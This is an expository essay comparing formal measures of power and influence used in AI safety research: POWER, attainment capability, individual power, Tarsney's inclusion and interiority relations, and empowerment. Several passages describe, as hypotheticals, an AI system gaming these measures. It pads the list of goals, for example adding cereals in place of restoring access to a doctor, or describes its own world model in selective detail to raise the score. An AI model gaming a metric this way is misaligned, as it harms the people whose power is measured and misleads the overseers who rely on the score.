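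This answers part of the objection. Unlike POWER, the actor-relative score can jump when an actor gains something it couldn't already count on. But an agent that knows the code scores 0.9 both before and after it opens the door. Whether this is a fault depends on what we want to know. A guard should worry when the agent learns the code, because waiting until the door opens would be too late. But if we want to know who controls the things behind the door right now, it seems odd to say that the agent does before it has opened the door.

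The problem is smaller for plans that might fail. Suppose the agent's plan for getting through the door works 70% of the time, and the agent keeps its two original outcomes if the plan fails. Its score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6667 = 0.83 before it tries, and rises to 0.9 if it gets through. The less reliable the plan, the more of the gain comes when the agent carries it out.

### Attainment capability

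Heitzig and Potham develop a measure along these lines for people. They start from a model of how likely a person is to take each action in each state, given the goal the person is pursuing, rather than trying to separate plans a person could find from those they couldn't.

A goal, in their framework, is a set of states in which the person has what they want. A person's attainment capability C(s) for a goal, starting from state s, is as follows:

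- C(s) = 1 if s is one of the goal states.
- C(s) = 0 if s is not a goal state and everything ends there.
- C(s) = γ × the average of C(s′) in all other cases, where s′ is the next state.

The average weights each possible next state by its probability, given how this person would pursue this goal and how everyone else, including any AI system, would behave. Each step of delay multiplies the result by the person's discount rate γ. Attainment capability is therefore the probability that the person reaches the goal, with later success counting for less.

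With a discount rate of 0.9, the capability of a traveller who wants to get to the beach is 1 at the beach, 0.9 at the station and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at home. If she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time at each step, ending up at the museum or in the café, her capability falls to 0.81 at the station and about 0.66 at home. A newcomer who doesn't know about the station goes to the café and has a capability of 0 for reaching the beach.

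Unlike optimal value, attainment capability doesn't add up rewards over time or give partial credit. The café's view of the sea doesn't count toward the goal of being at the beach. If a view of the sea has value, it has to be a separate goal.

Heitzig and Potham derive much of this formula from a list of conditions. For example, capability should be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. It should be 1 only when the person has already reached it, because a goal can lose its relevance while someone is still pursuing it. The conditions imply that capability depends on an average over next states, but leave some freedom in how to transform the numbers before and after averaging. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest option, multiplying by a discount rate, and call this a pragmatic choice.

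Under the condition about 0, if the model gives the person any chance of making the right twitches by accident, their capability to escape the firing squad is above 0. But it would be too small to make a practical difference.

The model of human behaviour accounts for most of the limits on what people can find and carry out. In Heitzig and Potham's example, people act partly out of habit, following social norms, and partly by choosing actions they think will serve their goal. When they choose, they make mistakes. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(β × value), where value is how well the action seems to serve the goal and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks good actions. With β = 0, the person chooses at random, and with a very large β, they almost always choose the best action. β can also vary with the situation, which would give an AI system a reason to create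 situations in which people choose well.

This removes Filan's worry for the purposes of calculation, because the model is built with a place for a goal. But the model also has to predict how people would pursue goals they have never had, and we can only observe them pursuing goals they do have. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in the model could lead to "wishful thinking". For example, if the model overestimates people's technical skill, an AI system could give them controls they can't operate and count this as an increase in their power.

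### Asking for confirmation

Allowing for mistakes can change which of two situations gives a person more power. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that will do either A or B when a person tells it to. The robot can commit to asking for confirmation some number of times before it acts. If the person fails to confirm, they start over.

Suppose the person has a discount rate of 0.99 per step and makes a mistake 10% of the time, both when giving the order and when confirming it. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability to get what they want is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. If the robot asks for confirmation once, it does the wrong thing only if the person makes two mistakes in a row, and the capability rises to about 0.964. Asking once is best, since a second confirmation lowers the capability slightly, to 0.958. The extra delay reduces it more than the extra safety increases it.

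For a person who never makes mistakes, the same three numbers are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. A measure that assumes perfect choices would count every confirmation as a small loss of power, because a confirmation only delays someone who never makes mistakes.

### How many options to offer

Heitzig and Potham's result about menus also depends on mistakes. Suppose a person chooses once from a menu of k options, each of which leads to a different outcome, and each outcome is a possible goal. The person is e^β times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular one of the others. Ignoring the discount for the single step, their capability for each goal is

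C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

Heitzig and Potham combine a person's capabilities for all their possible goals into a single number in bits, which they call individual power. When there are k goals and the person has the same capability C for each, individual power is log₂(k × C^ζ). The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to reliability, so halving the chance of attaining each goal reduces individual power more than halving the number of goals does.

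Adding an option to the menu has two effects. It increases k, because there is one more thing the person could get. It also reduces C, because there is one more thing they could pick by mistake. When the menu is short, the first effect is larger, and when it is long, the second is. To find where they balance, we set the derivative of individual power with respect to k equal to zero. This gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and so

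k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

If β = 3, the person is about 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. If ζ = 2 as well, the best menu has 19 options.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one intended | Individual power (bits) | Power of a perfect chooser (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

A perfect chooser always gains from having more options, but the person who makes mistakes has less power with 100 options than with 5. With 365 options, they have slightly less power than if they had only one.

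The best menu length rises steeply with β, from about 6 options when β is 2 to about 54 when β is 4. The result also depends on the preference for reliability. As ζ approaches 1, the best menu grows without limit, and if ζ were exactly 1, extra options would never reduce power. Someone who values a small chance of each of many things as much as a large chance of each of a few would therefore reject the conclusion, even if they agreed about how often people make mistakes.

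The model of mistakes is also crude because it assumes that each extra option adds the same risk of error, however the options are organised. But people can find one name among 100,000 in an alphabetical directory. Under the model, they would have a 0.02% chance of picking the right one with β = 3, and β would have to be about 16 for a 99% chance. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, so they could treat a good index as raising it. An AI system would then have to estimate β separately for each way of presenting the options, and if its estimate was too low, it would withhold options that people could have handled easily.

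## Choosing the goals and combining them

Every measure of power across goals needs a set of goals and a way to combine the results. In the discussion after the 2020 talk, Habryka, an audience member, said that this part of TurnTrout's account had confused him most. Averaging over goals requires choosing weights for them. If we drew only from very strange goals, held by agents that like being unable to do things, those agents would care about shutting themselves off rather than gaining power.

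Turner and colleagues concede that POWER "is sensitive to choice of distribution". For example, if the distribution contains only the goal of being shut down, even the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

Less extreme weights can also change the ranking. Suppose a running agent can choose between two outcomes but can't switch itself off, and another agent is off for good. With uniform rewards, the running agent's POWER is 2/3 and the other's is 1/2. Now let a share w of the goals give a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else. The running agent's POWER falls to (1 − w) × 2/3, while the other's rises to w + (1 − w)/2. The agent that is off therefore counts as more powerful when w is greater than 1/7, or about 14%.

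No choice of weights can rank a switched-off agent above a running one if the running agent can switch itself off in one step. The running agent can then get everything the switched-off agent gets, so it scores at least as high for every goal. The weights affect the ranking of two situations only when each offers something the other doesn't.

### Treating every state alike

TurnTrout replied that we can assume a finite number of states and treat them all alike. One way is to use the maximum-entropy distribution, which builds in as little information as possible. For rewards between 0 and 1, this is the uniform distribution used in the examples so far. A weaker assumption is that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. He thought this recovered the normal notion of power without needing much information about which goals are reasonable.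 He also said it was unclear what the maximum-entropy distribution would be over infinitely many utility functions, and that his theorems covered only finite MDPs.

The paper has another way of treating states alike, which Turner and colleagues compare to voting. The method starts with any goal and swaps the rewards between states in every possible way. Each version of the goal counts as a vote for whichever of two states has more POWER under it. In the travel example, a goal that gives the café a reward of 1 and everywhere else 0 has five versions, one for each place. The café has more POWER than the station under the version that rewards the café, while the station has more under the versions that reward the beach and the museum. The other two versions are ties, so the station wins by two votes to one.

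Turner and colleagues prove that a state can't lose such a vote if its options include a relabelled copy of the other state's options. This holds for any starting distribution of goals. The vote gives every version the same weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some versions may be more likely than others in practice. For example, developers who train a system to accept being shut down are more likely to produce a goal that favours shutdown than a random relabelling of that goal. The vote is therefore a reasonable answer to Habryka only for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals.

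Counting how many goals each action is better for can also give a different answer from averaging. Suppose one action gives every goal a value of 0.6, while another gives 40% of goals a value of 1 and the rest 0.5. The second action has the higher average, 0.7, but the first is better for 60% of goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which, for this kind of reason, seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. Because POWER is an average, a forecaster who wants to know what most agents will do needs the count instead.

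### Redescribing the states

Treating states alike gives a definite answer only once we have decided what counts as a state. Suppose the café has three tables, and we count sitting at each one as a separate state with its own independent reward. A traveller who enters the café can choose among three final states, so her POWER there rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The station's POWER is still 2/3, so the café now has more than the station, although nothing in the town has changed.

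In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner discusses an objection of this kind, in which a dead end is really a million states that look similar to us. In another version, an unread blog records everything the agent has done. If the blog is part of the state, different histories never lead to the same state. As long as the agent always has the same number of actions, its future branches in the same way wherever it starts. With independent rewards, every state then has the same POWER. A restrained agent would score as high as a free one if it had as many movements to record.

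Turner once agreed that the choice of states is subjective, but now thinks this is wrong. He holds that the way an agent is built and the dynamics of its task determine the model. For instance, if a game-playing program can only ever be rewarded for what is on the screen, a blog outside the game isn't part of its state.

This works when engineers have fixed what a system's goals can refer to. It is less helpful for a person, who may well care which table she gets, or for a system that follows written instructions, since someone could ask it to get a particular table. It also doesn't help a forecaster predict the behaviour of systems that nobody has designed yet.

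### Ranking options without weights

Tarsney tries to avoid relying on a particular set of weights. He models an agent that moves through a decision tree until it reaches one of a finite number of final outcomes. The agent cares only about which outcome it reaches. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. Roughly, an agent's position is more powerful if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

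To find out whether agents would choose more powerful positions, Tarsney considers an agent with a randomly generated utility function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each outcome. He makes three assumptions about how it is generated:

- It favours no outcome in advance. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function.
- It doesn't rule out any range of utility functions.
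- The probability that the agent is indifferent among all the outcomes is zero.

Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or uniformly distributed. The agent maximizes its expected utility and chooses at random between equally good options. He defines four ways one position can have more power than another, and proves how the agent would choose between them in each case.

| Relation | X has more power than Y if | Chance that the agent chooses X |
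|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and at least one more | More than half, but less than 1 |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie inside X's range, with room to move in every direction | 1 |
| Inclusion after relabelling | X would include Y's lotteries if we swapped the names of some outcomes | At least half |
| Interiority after relabelling | Y's lotteries would lie inside X's range if we swapped the names of some outcomes | More than half, but less than 1 |

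A simple case of inclusion is a choice between getting tea for certain and being able to choose tea or coffee. If no agent is indifferent between the two drinks, half of all agents prefer coffee and so want the choice. The other half prefer tea, which they can get either way, so they choose at random. In total, 75% choose the position with more power, which offers both drinks. In general, the larger set contains a lottery at least as good as the best one in the smaller set, and for some utility functions it contains a better one.

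Tarsney uses inclusion to explain why survival and information are useful for most goals. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and if it had survived, it could usually have got the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information can't remove any lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns. An agent that learns a keypad's code, for example, can still enter a random number. So this framework, unlike POWER, can distinguish an agent that knows the code from one that doesn't.

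Interiority is more demanding. Suppose Y gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while X lets the agent choose one outcome to have a probability of 1/2 and gives the others 1/4 each. Any agent that isn't completely indifferent does better with X, because it can make its favorite outcome more likely, and it would accept some risk to get X. If the agent values only one outcome, X is worth 1/2 to it and Y is worth 1/3, so it would try for X even if the attempt had almost a one-in-three chance of a worthless result. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome values X at 3/4 and Y at 2/3, so it would accept a risk of up to one in nine.

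Gallow has objected that some definitions of power make such claims empty. Tarsney grants that his proofs about inclusion and interiority are fairly elementary, but replies that they also show when an agent would be willing to give something up to gain power. A more serious limitation is that these relations rarely apply, because most real choices rule out something the alternative would have allowed. For example, the traveller can't get to the café from the station, so inclusion doesn't rank the station above the café.

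Relabelling removes this obstacle. If we swap the names of the café and the beach, the café's single outcome becomes one of the station's two. The station therefore has more power than the café by inclusion after relabelling. Two thirds of agents with strict preferences would choose the station, because only a third rank the café first among the three outcomes.

But inclusion after relabelling doesn't always make agents more likely to choose the position with more power. Tarsney gives a counterexample with three outcomes:

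| Choice | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers two lotteries, and the first is the same as the lottery from going up with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. Going down therefore gives more power by this relation. But agents go up if they prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if they prefer outcome 2, so they are equally likely to choose either. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

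Interiority after relabelling rules out such cases, but it doesn't guarantee what an agent will choose. Tarsney compares a free choice between two outcomes with a coin toss between two others. An agent that prefers both coin-toss outcomes to the other two will take the coin toss. If utilities are independent and uniform, about 71% of agents take the free choice. Tarsney doesn't assume a particular distribution, so he shows only that the figure is above 50%.

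### Why no complete ranking predicts what agents choose

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that this isn't because he chose the wrong relations. His example works with any number of outcomes from three up, and with three it is as follows:

- Option A lets the agent remove one outcome of its choice. The other two then have a probability of 1/2 each.
- Option B lets the agent raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 3/5. The other two have a probability of 1/5 each.

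Suppose an agent wants to avoid one outcome and is equally happy with the others, so the bad outcome has a utility of 0 and the others 1. With A it can rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1. With B it can't get the probability of the bad outcome below 1/5, so its expected utility is at most 4/5. Another agent wants one particular outcome and gets nothing from the others. It can get an expected utility of 1/2 with A and 3/5 with B. Tarsney calls the first agent "easy to please" and the second "hard to please".

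Both kinds of goal treat the outcomes alike, provided that each outcome is equally likely to be the special one. If almost all the agents in a population are easy to please, they will nearly always choose A, and if almost all are hard to please, they will nearly always choose B. Both populations can satisfy all three of Tarsney's assumptions. If we know only that the assumptions hold, we can't say which option the agents are more likely to choose, so no ranking that covers every pair of positions can predict the choice for every such population.

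For an agent between these extremes, the comparison depends on how good the middle outcome is. If the best outcome has a utility of 1, the worst 0 and the middle one v, then A is worth (1 + v)/2 and B is worth 3/5 + v/5, so A is better if v is more than 1/3. With independent, uniform utilities, two thirds of agents are above this threshold, and the average values are 0.625 for A and 0.6 for B. The uniform distribution settles the question only by assuming how often agents value the middle outcome above 1/3.

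TurnTrout's weaker assumption, that each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, doesn't settle the comparison between A and B. Suppose each outcome independently has a utility of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Ignoring agents that are indifferent among all three outcomes, the share that prefers A is exactly p, so it is 90% when good outcomes are common (p = 0.9) and 10% when they are rare (p = 0.1). The order of the average values also reverses. With p = 0.9 they are 0.986 for A and 0.940 for B, and with p = 0.1 they are 0.150 for A and 0.168 for B. Tarsney's assumptions don't allow a distribution that excludes utilities between 0 and 1, as this one does, but we can spread a tiny amount of probability over them without affecting the comparison.

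We can still give every position a score if we don't need the score to predict choices. Tarsney considers averaging, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give to that set. With three outcomes there are eight such sets, including the empty one. With option A, the agent can give any single outcome a probability of 1/2 and any pair a probability of 1, for an average of 0.6875. With option B, it can give any single outcome 3/5 and any pair 4/5, for an average of 0.65. A counts as more powerful, but an agent satisfied by only one of the three outcomes will choose B.

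Tarsney concludes that if a definition of power ignores how a class of agents gets its goals, it will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict the agents' choices. The result doesn't rule out all prediction, and he thinks it matters less when near-absolute power is within reach. It matters most for forecasts about ordinary trade-offs, such as whether an AI system would give up protection against a few disasters for a better chance at one big success.

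### Deriving a number from axioms

Tracking people's power doesn't require a prediction of what a random agent would choose, but it does require a number. Heitzig and Potham derive theirs from axioms, which are conditions they think any good measure should meet. They start with a list of possible goals and a person's attainment capability (the discounted probability of success) for each one. In plain words, their axioms for combining the capabilities are:

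- Only the capabilities matter, not which goal each one belongs to.
- Power rises whenever any capability rises, and does so without jumps.
- When we compare two situations, we can ignore any goal for which the person is equally capable in both.
- Adding a goal that the person has no chance of reaching changes nothing.
- Taking some capability from a less attainable goal and giving the same amount to a more attainable goal increases power.
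- Reducing every capability by the same factor, as a delay would, doesn't change which of two situations gives more power.
- If a person's life consists of two parts that don't affect each other, and each goal combines a goal from each part, then the person's power is the sum of their power in the two parts.

The first four axioms require us to transform each capability in the same way, add the results, and then possibly transform the total. The axiom about taking capability from one goal and giving it to another implies that the first transformation curves upwards, so that going from 80% to 90% adds more than going from 10% to 20%. The delay axiom then leaves only powers of the capability, C^ζ, with ζ greater than 1. Logarithms and negative powers would also satisfy the delay axiom if capabilities were always positive, but neither is defined for a capability of 0.

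The last axiom requires a logarithm of the total. Someone who can reliably attain any of 4 goals at work and any of 8 at home can attain any of 32 combinations. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so 2 bits and 3 bits make 5 bits. The result is

individual power = log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all goals on the list.

If a person can attain any of k goals with certainty, their power is log₂ k bits. This measure avoids the crowding at the top of the POWER scale because going from 99 to 999 attainable outcomes adds 3.3 bits.

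### What the reliability axiom commits us to

Heitzig and Potham illustrate the axiom about shifting capability with two cafés. One lets the customer choose tea or soup and reliably serves what they chose. The other lets the customer choose between a coin toss for tea or coffee and a coin toss for soup or juice. The customer can get either of two items for certain at the first café, and any one of four items with a probability of 50% at the second.

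| Value of ζ | Two goals for certain | Four goals at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

If ζ were 1, the customer would have equal power at each café. The axiom rules this out by requiring ζ to be greater than 1. With ζ = 2, the customer has 0 bits of power at the second café, because four goals at 50% add up to 4 × 0.5² = 1, the same as one certain goal.

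These figures leave out goals the person has already attained. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to satisfy at least one goal on the list, which adds at least 1 to the sum and keeps power from falling below 0 bits. If one attained goal is included, the scores with ζ = 2 are 1.58 bits and 1 bit, so the order doesn't change.

The preference for reliability seems sensible in the café example, but the axiom applies much more widely. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of being able to read again if she tries and a 10% chance of being able to walk again. With ζ = 2, these contribute 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A treatment that made reading certain and walking impossible would raise the total to 1. An AI system that maximized her individual power would choose this treatment for any ζ greater than 1, but many patients would not choose it.

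Heitzig and Potham take the opposite view about differences between people. They require people's combined power to increase when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. So their measure protects the person with the least power but not the goal with the lowest chance of success. Protecting that person doesn't logically require protecting that goal, but someone who objects to taking away a person's last chance at something important has a reason to reject the axiom.

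Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 on grounds of symmetry. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and each is a goal. A person who can choose any of them has 2 bits of power. If one particular outcome will happen whatever the person does, the person has 0 bits, which Heitzig and Potham interpret as neither the person nor nature having any power. If chance decides among the four with equal probability, they regard nature as having all the power and think the score should be −2 bits, as far below 0 as full control is above it. Only ζ = 2 gives this score.

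The argument depends on a random outcome being worse for the person than a fixed one, but the person has no influence over either. A measure of influence alone would give both the same score, which requires ζ = 1. The case for ζ = 2 is therefore weaker than the case for some preference for reliability, and it would be sensible to report results for several values of ζ.

### Goals that count equally, and goals already met

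The axiom that only capabilities matter means every goal on the list counts the same. Being able to get a second brand of toothpaste adds as much as being able to see a doctor, if both are certain. Heitzig and Potham want to avoid relying on what people want, because they think people's goals change and are hard to identify. They mention that an AI system could gradually learn which goals are likely and weight the sum accordingly. But that would bring back the weights that Habryka asked about, and the system might learn them wrongly.

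The delay axiom rules out preferring variety when prospects are excellent but a single dependable goal when they are poor, although that preference seems reasonable. With ζ = 2, for example, one certain goal gives a total of 1 and three goals at 60% each give 1.08, so the three goals give more power. If all the capabilities shrink to a tenth of their size, the choice is between one goal at 10% and three at 6% each, and the axiom requires that the three goals still give more power.

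The formula also counts goals that are met without the person doing anything. Suppose a prisoner's cell always has warmth, light, food and music. If each of these is a goal on the list, all four capabilities are 1 and the prisoner gets 2 bits of power, the same as someone who can freely choose any one of four mutually exclusive outcomes. The formula therefore fails Oberman's "steering, not luck" requirement, just as POWER does. Anyone using it to monitor people's power could overestimate the power of people who are comfortable but have little control.

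### Gaming the list of goals

The formula adds up capabilities rather than averaging them, so adding goals to the list never lowers the score. The axiom about unreachable goals lets us include immortality without making every agent look weaker, but it also means that splitting an attainable goal into several versions raises the score.

Suppose the list contains only two goals, having breakfast and seeing a doctor, and a person can reliably achieve both. Their power is 1 bit. If they lose access to the doctor, but someone replaces "have breakfast" with eight goals, one for each cereal in the cupboard, their power rises to 3 bits. If an AI system's objective is to increase this number and it can influence the list, adding cereals to the list may be easier than restoring access to the doctor.

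Heitzig and Potham warn that having to specify a list of goals invites both honest mistakes and manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. They also say that a faulty training process could produce "convenient" but inaccurate lists, and call for thorough, independent attempts to break the whole approach.

Their suggested remedy is to take the list directly from the world model by making every state a goal. This is simplest when the possible futures form a tree, with only one route to each state. If the person moves towards each goal one step at a time, we can then calculate power by working backwards:

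2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × the sum, over next states s′, of P(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′)

Here I(s) is individual power in state s, γ is the person's discount rate, and P(s′) is the probability that the person reaches s′ if they try. The 1 stands for the goal of being in s, which the person has already achieved.

In the travel example, with ζ = 2, a discount rate of 0.9 and a traveller who makes no mistakes, the café, the beach and the museum each give 0 bits because they lead nowhere else. The station gives log₂(1 + 0.81 × 2) = 1.39 bits, and home gives log₂(1 + 0.81 × (1 + 2.62)) = 1.98 bits. The calculation doesn't require a list of goals, and it is quicker because it doesn't deal with each goal separately.

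The remedy makes the list harder to tamper with, but the score now depends on how the model divides the world into states. If the café's three tables are separate states, the café gives 1.78 bits and overtakes the station, as it did under POWER. A system that helps to build its own world model could raise the score by describing some parts of the world in more detail than others. When several routes lead to the same place, the formula counts each route as a separate goal, so a second road to the beach adds to the traveller's power even if she never has a reason to use it.

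Making every state a goal doesn't fix the problem with luck either. Suppose the traveller is locked in a railway carriage that passes ten stations, one an hour. She has no choices, but she is certain to reach all ten states. Together with her present state, they give her 2.25 bits, which is more than she had at home with the whole town to choose from.

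## Counting influence without naming goals

Several of the problems with POWER and individual power come from having to choose goals. Empowerment avoids these problems because its definition doesn't include goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes.

The definition comes from the theory of communication, where a channel is anything that carries information from one end to the other, such as a telephone line. Here the agent's actions go in at one end, and the later state of the world comes out at the other. Suppose the agent picks its actions at random, and an observer who sees only the later state tries to work out what the agent did. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that the observer could gain on average:

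empowerment = the maximum of [H(S) − H(S given A)]

A is the agent's sequence of actions, and S is the state after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty; n equally likely possibilities have an entropy of log₂ n bits. The bracket measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state, which equals how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the actions. The maximum is taken over every way of picking actions at random. This random choice differs from how an agent seeking empowerment would act, as Salge, Glackin and Polani point out in *Empowerment* (2013).

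If the result of every sequence of actions is certain, H(S given A) is 0, and empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results the agent can bring about. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) uses this rule throughout. In the travel example, the traveller at home can be in any of three places after two hours, so her empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. From the station she can be in either of two places, which gives 1 bit, and from the café only one, which gives 0 bits.

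Empowerment falls when the outcomes of actions are partly random. Suppose a drinks machine has a button for tea and a button for coffee, and 10% of the time it pours the other drink. The drink is imperfect evidence of which button someone pressed, so empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the machine pours the wrong drink half the time, empowerment is 0. If it always pours the wrong drink, empowerment is back to 1 bit, because the drink again shows which button someone pressed.

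### What we gain by leaving goals out

In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) looked for a measure that could guide an animal or robot before it had any specific drives. They wanted to calculate it the same way for any agent, and they wanted it to depend only on the near future so that the agent gets quick feedback. They argue that more specific measures of success often amount to having options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to move somewhere better, and money gives a person more opportunities. Counting the available moves is also a good rule of thumb in board games such as Othello.

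Leaving goals out also appeals to designers of AI assistants, because an assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment doesn't have to guess what the person wants. Several research groups have proposed or built assistants that work this way.

Empowerment also meets Oberman's requirement that a measure of power track "steering, not luck". The traveller locked in the railway carriage scores 0, because nothing she does changes where she goes. The prisoner in the comfortable cell and an agent that is permanently switched off also score 0, whatever anyone's goals are.

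But empowerment does not measure reliability itself. A customer who can choose between a coin toss for tea or coffee and a coin toss for soup or juice has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as a customer who can choose between tea and soup for certain. In both cases, what the customer gets shows which option they chose.

### Choosing how far ahead to look

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER is better suited to MDPs than empowerment is, partly because empowerment's horizon is arbitrary and doesn't reflect the agent's discount rate. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. Suppose a courier travels from a depot to either of two villages, has to return to the depot, and repeats this forever. The courier's empowerment at the depot is 1 bit for a horizon of one step, 0 for two steps and 1 for three. It keeps alternating as the horizon grows, whereas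 POWER approaches a definite value as the discount rate approaches 1.

They also show that two situations can have equal empowerment at every horizon even though one gives the agent more control. Suppose one traveller chooses fish or pasta for lunch and then separately chooses a film or a concert for the evening. Another has to buy a package that pairs fish with the film or pasta with the concert. If the evening's state doesn't record what they ate, each traveller can bring about two results by lunchtime and two by the evening, so both have 1 bit of empowerment at either horizon. But only the first traveller can have both the lunch and the evening she prefers, whatever her tastes are. POWER gives her the higher score when rewards are independent draws from the same distribution.

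Turner and colleagues concede that we could adjust empowerment for such cases, perhaps by counting whole trajectories (sequences of states) instead of final states. The first traveller then has four possible trajectories, or 2 bits, and the second has two, or 1 bit, which fixes the comparison between them. The courier's score no longer goes up and down as the horizon gets longer, but it grows without limit, so we still have to choose a horizon.

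### What the agent believes it can do

Klyubin and colleagues deliberately ignore how the agent actually behaves. They compare this to removing its controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Empowerment therefore has the same fault as POWER: it counts plans the agent would never find. The agent at the keypad can already reach two outcomes, and seven more are behind a locked door. If we count only which outcome it ends up with, it has log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of empowerment whether or not it knows the code.

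Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish two versions of the measure. Objective empowerment uses the true probability of each result, while subjective empowerment uses the probabilities the agent believes. An agent that gets one guess and doesn't know the code has a subjective empowerment of about 1 bit, because it expects to be left choosing between its original two outcomes. When someone tells it the code, this rises to 3.17 bits. Subjective empowerment therefore depends on the agent's information, as TurnTrout's actor-relative measure does.

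The two measures differ when the agent is wrong. If it is certain of a code that doesn't work, its subjective empowerment is 3.17 bits even though it can't open the door, whereas the same mistake can lower its actor-relative score. Subjective empowerment measures the power an agent thinks it has. Wilson and colleagues recognise this and say that ideally we would measure "true empowerment", meaning what the agent can actually do, but they don't have a way to calculate it.

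A simple maze illustrates subjective empowerment. One arm contains cheese and the other gives an electric shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. The agent can go left, right, or to a cue that shows where the cheese is. If it goes left or right, it is stuck there.

| Situation | What the agent expects | Subjective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Left and right look the same, so it has two distinguishable options | 1 bit |
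| After going left or right | Every action has the same result | 0 bits |
| After visiting the cue | All three actions have different results | 1.58 bits |

Visiting the cue increases the agent's empowerment because the agent learns something. Someone who could already see where the cheese was would count three different results from the start.

Wilson and colleagues also distinguish what an agent could do from what it could do given its preferences, which they call its "actual" empowerment. In an example they take from Polani, a football player can kick the ball almost anywhere, but one who wants to score and faces an open goal has only one option. An agent in the maze that loves cheese always has 0 bits of actual empowerment, because it will always go to the cue and then to the cheese. Actual empowerment is therefore a poor measure of power, since it would be zero for an agent that knows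 exactly what it wants and can get it.

The results for the maze depend on what counts as an observation. In a standard software version, the agent also observes its position, and there are 24 possible observations. Every action then leads to a different set of observations, so empowerment is already at its maximum at the start and visiting the cue does not increase it. As with POWER, counting the café's three tables as separate places also gives the café a higher value than the station, 1.58 bits compared with 1.

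Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) similarly uses a "sensor" to select which parts of the future state count. Either approach would remove irrelevant detail, but someone has to decide what is relevant, which brings back a weaker form of the choice of goals. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) instead counts only the action sequences that fit within the agent's initial budget. This would exclude a train journey for a traveller without the fare, but not a plan within her budget that she would never think of.

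### From influence to goals

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) relates empowerment to individual power, which is the sum of a person's chances of attaining each goal on a list. In the paper's setup, a person pursues one of N goals for a fixed number of steps, alongside a robot that doesn't know which goal the person is pursuing.

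To connect the two measures, they introduce a third, goal revelation. It is the amount that an observer could learn, on average, about which goal the person is pursuing by watching the trajectory:

goal revelation = H(goal) − H(goal given trajectory)

With four equally likely goals, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If the person goes to a different room for each goal, the trajectory removes all of that uncertainty, and goal revelation is 2 bits. If the person does the same thing whatever their goal, goal revelation is 0. It can also be less than 2 bits because different actions have results that look alike.

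For empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole trajectories and let the person respond to events along the way. They prove that

floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment.

The floor is a number calculated from individual power. To see why it holds, imagine an observer who waits to see which goal the person attains and guesses that this was the one they were pursuing. If people usually get what they pursue, the guess is usually right, so the trajectory must contain a good deal of information about the goal. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns the observer's error rate into bits:

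floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^I/N

Here I is individual power, e is the highest error rate the observer could have, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If e is no lower than the error rate of random guessing, the floor is 0. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of attaining each of four goals, and we set the reliability exponent ζ to 1. Then e is 0.1 and the floor is 1.37 bits, out of a possible 2.

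The proof assumes that all the goals are equally likely, that no trajectory achieves more than one of them, and that the person hasn't achieved any at the start. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower bound for overlapping goals and propose estimating it from records of how people use a system.

The upper limit holds because the person's goal can affect the world only through their actions. A trajectory can't contain more information about the goal than the actions convey, and empowerment is the most information that any way of acting could convey.

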